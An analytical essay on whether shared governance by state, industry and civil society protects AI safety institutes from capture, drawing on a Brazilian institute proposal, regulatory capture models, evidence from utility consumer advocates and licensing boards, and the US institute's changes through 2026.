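# Shared governance by state, industry and civil society as a protection against capture in AI institutes

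## The institutes and the argument for sharing their governance

An AI safety institute is a government-linked technical body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, the month of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, and other governments followed over the next fifteen months. Most have no regulatory power. They run tests, publish methods and findings, and advise ministers, so their influence depends on whether governments, companies and the public believe them.

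Nearly all of the institutes are part of the state. *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil*, published in English on 18 September 2025, instead proposes an institute that several sectors of society would govern together, so that no single sector could take it over. The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio (ITS Rio), a research organisation, wrote it with the support of the Brazilian Center for International Relations (CEBRI), a think tank. Whether sharing control protects a technical body in this way is a much older question than AI. The proposal is a good place to start because it sets out the reasoning briefly and concedes some of the costs.

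### What the institutes do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts "safety evaluations" at the centre of what the British, American and Japanese institutes do. In an evaluation, testers give an AI system a range of tasks to see how it behaves and what it can do, looking for particular dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The institutes also have three broader functions, which support evaluations but are not limited to them. They do research, most of it empirical, on how to test AI systems and make them safer. They develop standards, which in the American and Japanese cases means drafting common procedures with a light touch. They also connect governments, industry and society, both at home and through an international network founded in San Francisco in November 2024.

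The institutes began small. In late 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues, the American institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff. The British one had much more, with about £100 million and dozens of researchers.

Araujo and colleagues reserved the term "first wave" for three institutes, those of Britain, the United States and Japan. ITS Rio and CEBRI extend it to eight, adding Singapore, Canada, France, South Korea and the European Union, and they end the wave with the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The longer list is more useful for thinking about governance because it includes more arrangements, but its members differ in their powers. The original three were defined partly by their lack of regulatory powers, while the EU's AI Office regulates the Union's whole AI market in addition to testing.

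A government runs each of the eight institutes, but their arrangements differ a good deal. The comparison below follows CEBRI and shows where five of them stood in early 2025.

| Country | Where the institute sits | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Inside a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Staff hired from the private as well as the public sector |
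| United States | Inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce | Technology companies and industry groups, as partners |
| Singapore | In the Digital Trust Centre, which has links to Nanyang Technological University | The local research community |
| South Korea | In a consortium under the supervision of the Ministry of Science and ICT | Member organisations from industry, academia and research |
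| France | In a network, INESIA, with no legal form of its own, under the defence secretariat and the enterprise directorate | Existing national bodies for cybersecurity, computer science, metrology and digital regulation |

South Korea comes closest to sharing governance of its institute. Companies are members of the Korean institute, whereas in Britain they at most provide recruits and partners. However, a ministry still supervises the Korean consortium.

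All of these institutes have an awkward relationship with the companies whose products they test. Araujo and colleagues report a criticism that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. ITS Rio and CEBRI describe the same difficulty for governments. The state needs to work closely with business to build its own technical capacity, but business knows far more about the technology. An institute without regulatory powers cannot order a company to share what it knows.

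### Capture, domination and independence

People who worry about this relationship usually call the danger "capture". A body meant to serve the public is captured when it consistently serves one interested party instead, because that party has deliberately made it do so. The party may be a company, a whole industry or a government.

The last part of that definition, about intent and action, is meant to keep the term from covering everything. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers blame capture for almost any regulatory failure, often on little evidence. Their best example is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general. He advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised the railroads. Olney wrote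 that the older such a commission grew, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it contains only a prediction by someone with an interest in the matter, not evidence of what the commission went on to do.

A second example in the same book concerns safety rules on cotton dust. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the rules once they had paid to comply with them, and inferred that the firms now valued the rules as a barrier against newcomers. He may be right, but Carpenter and Moss point out that the rules could also have lasted because of inertia, because American lawmaking can stall at many points, or because the public liked them.

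The Korean AI institute's first director described it as an organisation that supports Korean AI companies by reducing the risks that hold back their competitiveness. This description alone does not establish capture, because a government may decide for its own reasons that helping national firms is in the public interest and write that into an institute's mission. Showing capture would require evidence that the firms brought about this mission and that the institute continues to put their interest above the public's.

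Domination is different from capture and easier to establish. One actor dominates a body when it can decide what the body does or says without anyone else's agreement. Much of the evidence is in the body's statute or bylaws, which set out who appoints the director, approves the budget and signs off on publications. A dominated body is not necessarily captured, since a ministry may hold complete power over its institute and use that power to serve the public well. A body may also be captured when several parties share control of it on paper, if one of them gets its way with all the rest.

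Independence means that a body can choose its questions, reach its findings and publish them without permission from a party that has a stake in them. Multisectoral governance, which many writers call "multistakeholder" governance, divides control of a body among state, industry and civil society, often with academia as a fourth group. This can conflict with independence, because AI companies have a stake in what a testing institute publishes about AI. If their representatives on the board can block a publication, the institute is not independent, even though no single party dominates it. Its independence therefore depends largely on which decisions the parties share.

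It also depends on what "sharing" amounts to. Three arrangements pass under that name:

- **Consulting outsiders.** The institute asks companies, academics or campaigners for their views and then decides alone. The EU's AI Office hears from outside experts through forums and expert groups.
- **Giving outsiders seats.** Outsiders belong to a board or a consortium, see its papers and speak at its meetings, perhaps with a vote, but another party can still overrule them. In Canada a board of experts from the country's three leading AI research institutes guides the safety institute, while a ministry oversees it.
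- **Giving outsiders control.** The body cannot take certain decisions, such as choosing a director or withholding a finding, unless the outsiders agree.

Only the third changes who can dominate the body. ITS Rio and CEBRI recognize the difference. They observe that governments tend to only inform and consult outsiders about their initiatives, and they ask for collaboration as a minimum. They also say that every first-wave institute has participation from several sectors, so they must think the institutes lack something beyond participation.

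### The argument for a shared institute

The Brazilian institute would have six features. Experts would lead it; it would advise and not regulate; it would reuse existing test methods where it could; it would connect national and international bodies; and it would serve the common good. The remaining feature, which comes first on the list, is independent governance. ITS Rio and CEBRI do not lay out their case for it step by step, but one can reconstruct it as follows:

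1. A single actor that runs a body can reshape it quickly, and the body then loses its independence.
2. When several sectors share control of a body, it is harder for any one actor to take it over.
3. People are readier to trust a shared body, and so readier to give it information.
4. Therefore neither the government alone nor the private sector alone should control the institute. It should be "potentially independent".

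The first premise has the most support. CEBRI attributes the lesson to discussions at the Paris summit and records two events that fit it. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute came under review after the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI risks. Governments can clearly change such bodies quickly, but it is less clear how far the two cases support the rest of the argument. CEBRI treats the British change as a shift of emphasis that left the institute's structure largely alone. And when an elected government redirects its own agency, it shows that it dominates the agency, which nobody doubted, but this does not amount to capture. Some people would go further and call the power to redirect a public body part of democratic accountability. Preventing any government from steering an institute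 would protect it from a bad government, but would also put it out of reach of voters who want a change.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise, which the text states in three strengths. Shared governance helps to avoid capture, makes it "less likely", or would prevent any single agent from taking control without the clear support of the others. The third version is close to true by definition, since one party cannot act alone if the rules require the others to agree. But it concerns domination by one party, while the weaker versions concern capture, which is the problem to be prevented. To get from one to the other, the text needs to show that representatives of different sectors will in fact resist each other, and sometimes they may not want to. A ministry that hopes to attract investment and an industry that hopes for gentle treatment could easily agree on a timid institute,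 and a board on which those two held most of the votes would let them have it. The third version permits this, because it rules out control only "without the clear support" of other stakeholders.

Shared governance could raise or lower companies' trust in an institute. A company might speak more freely to a body on whose board it sits than to an arm of the state, but it might speak less freely if competitors and campaign groups sit on the same board. ITS Rio and CEBRI offer no evidence on which effect is larger.

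The conclusion calls the institute "potentially independent", which the text explains as meaning that neither the government nor the private sector exclusively controls or manages it. This is a weak condition. A board on which officials held nine of the ten seats would arguably satisfy it, since the tenth member would make the government's control less than exclusive. The most sensible reading is that shared governance removes one obstacle to independence without securing it. The institute could be independent if its members then let it choose its questions and publish what it finds. Elsewhere CEBRI and ITS Rio write of a "truly independent" institute, a much stronger claim that the four steps above do not establish.

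They cite two precedents from internet governance: ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses, and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee. They do not examine how well either has resisted capture, or systematically compare shared bodies with state-run ones, so their only support for the second premise is these two examples and the plausibility of the idea.

The other institutions they hold up as models weigh against shared governance, since governments control all of them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science, has 195 member states, whose representatives take its strategic decisions in a plenary. The International Atomic Energy Agency is also an intergovernmental body. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which inspects the algorithms of large online platforms, reports to the European Commission. These institutions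 may still be good models for the work of a safety institute.

Microsoft partly funded the Brazilian text, as CEBRI and ITS Rio disclose in it. Microsoft sells AI products, so it has an interest in what any such institute can do. The proposed institute would have no regulatory powers, would promote opportunities as well as safety, and would allow industry a role in its governance, all of which a company could well like. This is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it hardly proves that Microsoft shaped the conclusions. Carpenter and Moss's warning about plausibility and proof applies here as much as to the railroads.

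### Two designs and what they cost

ITS Rio and CEBRI outline two ways to build the institute. The first is an independent centre outside the government, whose governance includes experts from different sectors. The second is an organisation that the government runs in real collaboration with others.

Only the first of these follows from the argument. If the problem with existing institutes is that a single actor can reshape them, then a state-run institute has the same problem, however closely it collaborates with others. It could avoid this only if its collaborators shared in the decisions that matter, such as the choice of director, and then "state-run" would not quite describe it. The test of potential independence allows the second design because it rules out only exclusive control.

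The alternative was probably kept because the first design is hard to build. The proposal acknowledges that an independent centre makes it difficult for members of the government to take part formally. This is a serious problem because the arrangement was meant to have state, industry and civil society check one another. Without officials, industry faces only academics and civil society groups, which usually have much less money and fewer staff to send to meetings. A design meant to stop the state from dominating could therefore leave industry as the strongest party.

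Shared governance in general also slows decisions and tends to make the body more cautious. CEBRI and ITS Rio mention both drawbacks briefly and weigh them against the gain in stability. Delay may be a serious problem for an institute that tests AI, because developers release new models every few months and a finding is much less useful once the next model is out. But a body that is slow to change direction is also slow to change at the wish of a new minister, so a designer cannot simply remove the slowness and keep the stability.

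The paper lists the difficulty of finding funds outside the state under the second design, but it would surely affect the first as well. Participants in the consultations suggested public funding, private funding or a mixture. For the mixture, they proposed either a new science and technology institution or an existing one such as Inmetro, Brazil's federal metrology institute, though choosing Inmetro would put the new body back inside the state.

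The text leaves out most of the details that would decide whether shared governance succeeds or fails. It does not specify the number of seats, who fills them, each sector's share of the votes, who can dismiss the director, or who decides whether a finding is published. It does ask that board members have expertise in AI as well as a constituency to represent, which narrows the field of candidates in a country where, according to the text, such expertise is scarce. ITS Rio and CEBRI call it an exploratory document and a starting point for debate, so it would be unfair to expect bylaws from it. But the quality of shared governance depends on its bylaws, and without them the argument is incomplete and cannot yet be tested.

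Their consultation on it shows the same difficulty on a small scale. They held two closed meetings under a rule that lets participants repeat what they heard without naming the speaker. The first, in Paris in February 2025, brought together more than 40 members of a worldwide network of research centres. The second, a month later, involved more than 25 Brazilian participants, two-thirds from government organisations and the rest from the private sector and academia. CEBRI's notice for a closed workshop in Brasília, *Artificial Intelligence Safety & Opportunities Institute (AISO) in Brazil*, listed civil society among the groups the organisers hoped to gather, but their published breakdown of the Brazilian meeting does not include that category.

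### The proposal in Brazil by late 2026

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had founded the institute. Political attention in Brazil had shifted to other bodies, most of them part of the state.

Congress has been considering a general AI law, Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024. According to an opinion article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), the bill and a companion bill from the president were still waiting for the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in May 2026. Rosero (2026), in *Crédito, datos y algoritmos*, still described the legal framework as under construction in mid-September.

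The companion bill deals with governance. IAB's *Indicacao no 121 2025 Mensagem 1.845 da Presidencia da Republica* (2025), a note from an association of Brazilian lawyers, says the bill provides for a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence and two committees, one for regulation and innovation and one of experts and scientists. These bodies would belong to a national system led by the data protection agency, the ANPD. Scientists would therefore have seats, but whether they would have any control depends on the powers the bill assigns to the council and the agency. Even then, a committee of experts inside a regulator's system would not amount to an independent centre.

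Brazil's federal government has its own project that overlaps with the proposed institute. In April 2025 it listed a National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI in its national AI plan, with a budget of 40 million reais, all from the national fund for science and technology. Participants in ITS Rio and CEBRI's consultations told the two organisations to monitor the centre. Convergencia Latina's *Lula announces supercomputer installation in Rio Grande do Norte* (2026) reports that the new phase of AI infrastructure President Lula announced in August 2026 included a structure for algorithmic transparency. This may be the same centre, now under way.

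The data protection agency is preparing to analyse AI systems without waiting for Congress. Lobato (2026), in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*, reported on 2 September that the agency was setting up an AI centre under its technological innovation department. Lucas Anjos, who heads the department, said the centre would build up computing infrastructure and specialist staff so that the agency could analyse AI systems within its existing remit. He added that, whatever happens to the bills, AI is already among the main concerns of the agency's enforcement and regulation teams.

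## Why a third party might make capture harder, and when it does not

ITS Rio and CEBRI do not explain why an institute controlled jointly by several sectors should be harder to capture than one controlled by a single sector. Economists and regulation scholars have studied the question since the 1980s, mostly in cases involving polluting factories, electricity companies and licensed trades. Their models show that adding a party makes capture harder in some circumstances, but in others it makes no difference or even leaves the public body easier to sway. The result depends largely on what the added party wants and what it can do on its own.

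### How cooperation turns into collusion

The lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite made the best-known argument for a third party in *Tripartism* (1991), an article that became a chapter of their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Tripartism means giving public interest groups a formal role beside the regulator and the regulated firm.

The model begins with two players, a regulator and a firm, who deal with each other repeatedly. A cooperative firm looks for the best way to cut its pollution, even where the rules do not require it, and a cooperative regulator overlooks minor violations in return. The figures below, from the political scientist John Scholz, show how much pollution the firm removes each year and what this costs it.

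| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the two meet only once, neither has a reason to cooperate. Whatever the regulator does, the firm saves $1 million by evading, and whatever the firm does, the regulator gets another 25 tons by being strict. They end up with 75 tons at $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

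Repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose each side starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other did last time, a strategy called tit for tat. A firm that starts to evade saves $1 million in the first round, but in every later round it pays $3 million instead of $2 million. With these figures, the firm does better by cooperating if each round matters to it more than half as much as the one before. How much the next round matters depends partly on how likely it is to happen, so cooperation is most likely between parties who expect to go on dealing with each other.

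The conditions that help regulators and firms cooperate can also help them collude. In an earlier study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that agencies were more cooperative and less inclined to prosecute when they regulated few firms, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms and recruited many inspectors from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that two explanations fit these findings equally well. Familiarity may help the two sides build trust and find better solutions, or it may let the firm win the regulator over. Even outright corruption is easier in a long relationship, because the parties can sound each other out slowly and the firm can buy the same favour repeatedly. Agencies usually guard against this by rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion, but both measures also make honest cooperation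 less likely.

AI safety institutes fit the description closely because they return to the same few companies for each new model. They also need those companies' cooperation, so they can hardly protect themselves by keeping their distance.

### Capture that does no harm

Ayres and Braithwaite then allow the firm to lobby. They measure capture by α, the weight the regulator gives to the firm's interests, with the remaining 1 − α going to the regulator's original goals. The scale runs from 0, where the regulator ignores the firm's interests, to 1, where it wants exactly what the firm wants. Surprisingly, they find that raising α somewhat above 0 can be a good thing.

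Capture is clearly harmful if the regulator and the firm were cooperating and the regulator becomes so sympathetic that the firm can evade the rules without any response. If they were already at odds, the same sympathy has mixed effects, because it saves the firm money but exposes the public to more pollution and gives firms that cheat an advantage over those that comply. Sympathy may also stop a regulator from demanding more of a firm that has already done its part. If such demands had kept them at odds, they can now cooperate, which benefits both the firm and the public. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture", though it would not count as capture in the stricter sense, since the public gains.

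It is difficult to stop a regulator from overreaching without also stopping it from punishing evasion. Suppose each side scores 4 for exploiting the other, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual hostility and 1 for being exploited. A regulator with an α of 0.4 values exploiting a cooperative firm at 2.8 (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1). This is less than the 3 it gets from cooperating, so it stops overreaching. But it values being exploited at 2.2 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4), which is more than the 2 it would get by fighting back, so it also stops punishing evasion. With these scores, both changes happen once α passes one third, and the firm will then evade because it prefers 4 to 3. With other scores, either change could happen at a lower α than the other.

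Ayres and Braithwaite rely partly on professional culture to solve this problem. They want regulators and the people around them to think as badly of an official who lets a cheating firm go as of one who bullies a cooperative firm.

### What a third party can do

The rest of their solution is to give rights to a public interest group, such as an environmental organisation or a trade union. The group can see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and take the firm to court under the same law if the regulator does not. The right to go to court gives the regulator and the firm a reason to take the group's views seriously when they negotiate.

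A firm that wants to evade the law now has to win over the group as well as the regulator, since either can enforce it alone. In the pollution example, evasion costs $3 million a year under a strict regulator and $1 million under a captured one, so capture is worth $2 million a year to the firm. Suppose that winning over each guardian costs $0.8 million a year. If the regulator were the only guardian, capture would leave the firm $1.2 million a year better off. With one group added, capturing both would cost $1.6 million and still pay. A second group would raise the total to $2.4 million, more than the firm can gain. Some guardians may also be impossible to bribe. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that any company would be foolish enough to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner.

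The right to information matters as much as the right to sue. A group with poor information will attack some firms that behave well and overlook others that do not, and both mistakes give firms less reason to behave. A group with no information does best by always attacking, whether or not the firm is cooperating. Scholz found, in a study of workplace safety across 34 American states, that enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. He measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and Ayres and Braithwaite reply that people who can only complain have little reason to cooperate. They also note that poor enforcement could have caused the complaints, rather than the other way around.

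Tripartism lets the third party act when everyone else disagrees, whereas under shared governance of a testing institute, a civil society board member usually has one vote among several. An institute with no regulatory powers also has no law for a third party to enforce. The closest equivalent would be a right to see the test results and publish a dissent without the board's permission.

### Who gains from silence

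Economists have studied capture by looking at what a regulator knows that others do not. The standard model comes from *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), a working paper published as an article in 1991. The model has three levels: a legislature, an agency and a firm. The firm's costs may be high or low, and at first only the firm knows which. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof. It cannot forge proof, so it can do favours only by hiding what it finds and telling the legislature that it found nothing.

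A low-cost firm wants the proof hidden, because a legislature that does not know the firm's costs pays it more than it needs. Economists call the excess a rent. The legislature can protect itself by paying the agency a bonus for handing over proof, too large for the firm to gain by matching. Suppose the rent is $10 million and the firm must spend $2 to give the agency $1 of benefit, because favours are risky and clumsy to deliver. The bonus then has to be $5 million. The legislature can also make secrecy less valuable to the firm by offering contracts with a smaller rent, but these give a high-cost firm less reason to reduce its costs.

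Laffont and Tirole then add a second interest group, residents who suffer from pollution that rises with the firm's output, and find that its pressure adds to the firm's instead of offsetting it. Without proof of the firm's costs, the legislature orders less output from a high-cost firm than it would with proof, so the residents would like the agency to hide proof that costs are high. The firm also gains from an uninformed legislature, which makes it and the residents "objective accomplices" even if they never meet. The better organised the residents are, the larger the firm's rent, at least when the legislature cannot do without the firm.

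This result depends on what the residents want. If the firm can install equipment that cuts pollution, an informed legislature will order more of it, and the residents have no reason to want anything hidden. So two parties with different interests do not necessarily check each other. For a body that produces information, the important question is whether each party gains when the information comes out. A company might want a worrying test result for its AI model kept quiet, and so might a ministry keen on AI investment. A campaign group that wants AI development to slow down would want that result published, but it might be content to see a reassuring one withheld.

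The residents in the model know what the agency found but have no way to tell the legislature. Laffont and Tirole concede in a note that better-organised consumers may improve matters if they act as watchdogs, bringing their own information and checking the agency. Their companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making: Regulatory Institutions* (1988), models advocacy groups that can use a public hearing to change what a pro-industry regulator has proposed. How well this works depends on how effective the groups are as watchdogs. The economists' account is therefore closer to tripartism than it first appears, because in both, a third party is useful if it can reveal hidden information.

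Another safeguard is to split the regulator's tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that this can limit the harm from collusion, even if none of the regulators is public-spirited. Roughly speaking, a regulator that holds only part of the information has less to sell. The result holds only if the regulators offer "safe" deals, which the firm would accept whatever its true characteristics. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that the firm keeps a smaller rent with two regulators than with one, but that the economy also uses its resources less efficiently.

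The members of a multisectoral board decide the same questions together, so the board does not divide work in this sense. Having one body test models and another publish the findings would be closer to a division of work.

### When three are easier to sway than one

Much depends on the constituencies themselves, as a simple hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose that three constituencies govern an institute and that an interested party needs the support of at least two to get its way. It can sway each with probability p, independently of the others. It wins over all three with probability p³ and exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p), so its chance of success is 3p² − 2p³.

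| Who controls the institute | Chance of success if p = 0.3 | Chance of success if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| Three independent constituencies, two needed | 0.216 | 0.648 |
| The same three, but in half of all cases one common influence sways all or none | 0.258 | 0.624 |
| The interested party holds one of the three seats and needs one more | 0.510 | 0.840 |

Sharing control among three constituencies makes capture harder if the probability p that each one gives in to an interested party is below 0.5, and easier if p is above 0.5. When p is above 0.5, needing only two of the three helps the interested party because it can fail to sway one and still succeed, whereas a single failure would stop it if there were only one controller.

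A common influence moves the result back towards that of a single controller. It removes half of the protection at p = 0.3, because the three constituencies behave as one in half of all cases. A shared funder, a shared source of technical advice, or a shared belief that the country must not fall behind in AI could have this effect.

The last row matters most for multisectoral governance, which gives industry a seat of its own. If industry is the party trying to capture the board, it already has one vote and needs only one of the other two members. Its chance of winning at least one is 1 − (1 − p)², which is always higher than p. Under these assumptions, a board of three with simple majority voting is easier for industry to capture than a single controller who is equally hard to sway. Tripartism avoids this because the firm has to win over every guardian. At p = 0.3, a firm that had to sway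 all three constituencies would have only a 0.027 chance of success, so the risk of capture depends heavily on voting rules and vetoes.

The example leaves out a lot. Real constituencies differ in how easily others can sway them. An interested party will try the weakest first and choose where to spend its money, so p is not fixed. But protection still needs constituencies that are each hard to sway and that no single influence can sway together, and counting seats does not show whether these conditions are met.

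### Captured groups, zealous groups and alliances of two

Companies can capture public interest groups too. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique from 1993, makes the general objection that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the subtle and varied influence of interest groups, and that giving such groups regulatory powers is therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare.

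Ayres and Braithwaite do not assume that the groups are pure. They would even let an association of car rental firms defend the public interest in well-made cars, because such firms know the product and want it to work. They rely on competition for the seat to keep the groups in check. A representative who sells out can lose the seat to a rival within the group, and the group can lose it to another group. Ayres and Braithwaite prefer this to appointing a further guardian to watch each group, because someone would then have to watch that guardian too.

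Braithwaite had seen something like this as head of the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which had the resources to join only about 50 standards committees at a time. According to *Tripartism*, the federation sometimes declined an invitation "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew it might still step in. Few members read the reports of the federation's representatives on government committees, but enough did to remove a representative occasionally. This kind of discipline needs rivals who can follow the material, and few organisations may be able to do so when the material is the test of an advanced AI system.

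A group may also be sincere and wrong. In 1995 the British government approved Shell's plan for disposing of the Brent Spar, an obsolete oil platform, based on an estimate that it held 50 tonnes of oil. Greenpeace put the figure at 5,500 tonnes and called a boycott, and Shell abandoned the plan. Later audits found between 75 and 100 tonnes. *Activists versus Captured Regulators* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2013) uses this case to introduce a model in which activists refuse all compromise, know less than the regulator and impose costs on everyone. Such activists can still do good if the regulator is captured. A regulator that gives a company's costs 50% too much weight will order a $10 million clean-up only if it is worth at least $15 million to the public. The threat of a boycott makes the regulator behave as if it were less biased. Because of the costs activists impose, this safeguard makes most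 sense where the bias is large.

A third party may more often be too weak than too zealous. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on Joseph Rees's study of American workplaces where managers and workers ran joint safety committees. The committees usually agreed quickly on practical solutions. When they did not, managers sometimes announced a decision without giving reasons, and the workers accepted it.

Even a strong and honest third party can lose to an alliance of the other two. Unions and employers in the Australian car industry had long joined forces to obtain high tariffs at the expense of car buyers, and Ayres and Braithwaite did not expect a consumer seat on the industry's official authority to change this. They hoped instead that consumers might sometimes find allies, such as industries that buy many cars, and that their representatives might become "credible watchdogs" who raise the alarm publicly.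 Such watchdogs may not stop a ministry and an industry from agreeing on a timid AI institute, but the case suggests that the outvoted member would need the freedom to speak publicly and evidence to support its warnings.

### Consumer advocates and public board members

Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case for tripartism as "purely theoretical". The best available test of a similar arrangement comes from American electricity regulation. State commissions set the prices utilities may charge and the return on equity they may earn (the profit allowed on shareholders' investment). Between 1970 and 2003, 33 states created a public advocate to represent consumers before the commission. By 2022 only five states had no consumer advocate, according to NCEP's *Consumer Advocates Mini Guide* (2022), which counts nonprofit advocates as well as public ones.

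These advocates do not vote. They see what the utility files with the commission, present their own evidence and witnesses, and can appeal to the courts. In 2009 an average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million. In a 2006 Illinois case, the utility Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11%. The consumer advocate hired an expert, who used a different valuation method to argue that this was far too high. The commission allowed 10.045%, slightly less than its own staff had recommended.

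Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, looked for such effects in 1,349 rate reviews of 186 utilities from 1980 to 2007. They allowed for lasting differences between states and for utilities putting off reviews when they expect a bad result. They estimated that an advocate lowered the permitted return by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of about 13.5%. For an average utility this meant $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of operating income. Reviews were also 14 percentage points less likely in states with an advocate.

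States that create advocates may also differ in ways that change over time, such as growing public anger at utilities. To address this, Fremeth and colleagues used the presence of a state ombudsman, an official who handles complaints about government, to predict which states would have an advocate. The estimated effect then rose to 0.83 points. This method works only if whatever leads a state to have an ombudsman does not also affect its utility commission, which is open to doubt. A lower return also does not prove there is less capture, because nobody knows exactly what the right return would be. The study does show that a third party with documents, staff and a right of appeal can probably change a regulator's decisions without having a vote.

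The study by Fremeth and colleagues also gives some support to critics of public interest groups. Most advocates have a mandate to represent all consumers, but household prices fell relative to those of businesses. The study estimates that this shift saved an average household $42 a year, compared with about $6 from the lower return on equity. Advocates may therefore have mainly moved costs from households, who vote, to other customers. The $42 estimate is fragile because it relies on only three states that created an advocate during the years it covers.

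Public members of occupational licensing boards can vote, unlike consumer advocates, but they seldom have enough votes to decide the outcome. These boards decide who may practise a trade or profession, and people who already practise it hold most of the seats. They can easily outvote the public members, according to *Choosing the Gatekeepers* (2022) by Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that campaigns against licensing barriers. The report counts 96 instances, in 23 states and 17 occupations, in which a professional association chooses the pool of candidates for the board. Some public seats may also not be filled as the law requires, a problem that the Badger Institute's *Wisconsin licensing boards are routinely in violation of law requiring public representation* reports in one state.

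Some evidence suggests that the balance of seats matters. The Center for the Study of Economic Liberty's *A Cosmetology Board Capture Index* (2020) measures how far licence holders and cosmetology schools dominate the boards that regulate cosmetologists. The Goldwater Institute, which favours looser licensing, reports that states where these insiders dominate least require about 340 days of training on average, compared with 435 where they dominate completely. Schools earn money from longer training, so capture would produce this pattern. But a strong trade association could win both the seats and the longer training requirements, in which case adding public members might change little.

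The evidence from medical boards is less encouraging. *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* compared American boards between 1993 and 2003, and public oversight appeared to make no difference to how often they disciplined doctors. Boards did so more often if they were larger, had more staff or were organisationally independent of the state government. More discipline is not always better, but a board that protected its own profession would presumably discipline too little, and public oversight did not visibly correct this.

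## Appointment, dismissal and reporting lines under one authority

The proposal by ITS Rio and CEBRI assumes that a single actor in charge of a body can reshape it quickly. When they published it, they could cite the British institute's new name and a review of the American institute. The American institute has since gone through much more, including three heads in four months of 2026. The two institutes and an American vaccine committee provide a fair test of the assumption.

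### How control works without a change in the law

A technical body's founding document usually describes its work in general terms. The director then makes most of the decisions about which AI models to test first, which risks to look for, whom to hire and when a report is ready to publish. Whoever appoints the director can therefore influence all of these decisions at once.

The power to dismiss directors affects their decisions even when nobody uses it. Directors who can lose their jobs overnight have reason to consider what their superiors would dislike, and may drop a project before anyone objects to it. This influence leaves no written order that a journalist or court could find.

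Reporting lines matter because the first person to receive a finding can question it, delay it or restrict who else sees it. That person usually also has a say in what the body studies next. A superior can also give the body's work to another agency, leaving it with the same name, staff and official duties but less to do.

A government can do all of this without new legislation. In the American case there was little law to change, because Congress had never written the institute's responsibilities into statute, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains.

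### The American institute from 2023 to 2026

The Department of Commerce created the institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a slide, NIST (2025) attributes the change to President Trump's direction and describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government. The department also told it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

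This first change was milder than the new name suggested. The centre stayed inside NIST and went on testing models. An advocacy group's response, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. At the end of 2025, an observer could reasonably have concluded that a new government had changed the emphasis and left the technical work alone.

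The larger changes began in April 2026, when Collin Burns, who had recently worked as a researcher at Anthropic, became the centre's director. The White House had him removed four days later, and Chris Fall replaced him. Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply chain risk (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). It is very unlikely that Burns was dismissed for anything he did in his four days at the centre.

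On 5 May the centre announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. The notice disappeared from the centre's website a few days later. According to Gold's CNN report *'It feels like early COVID'*, which is based partly on unnamed officials, the White House asked for the deletion because the notice would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning. The White House also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings between agencies.

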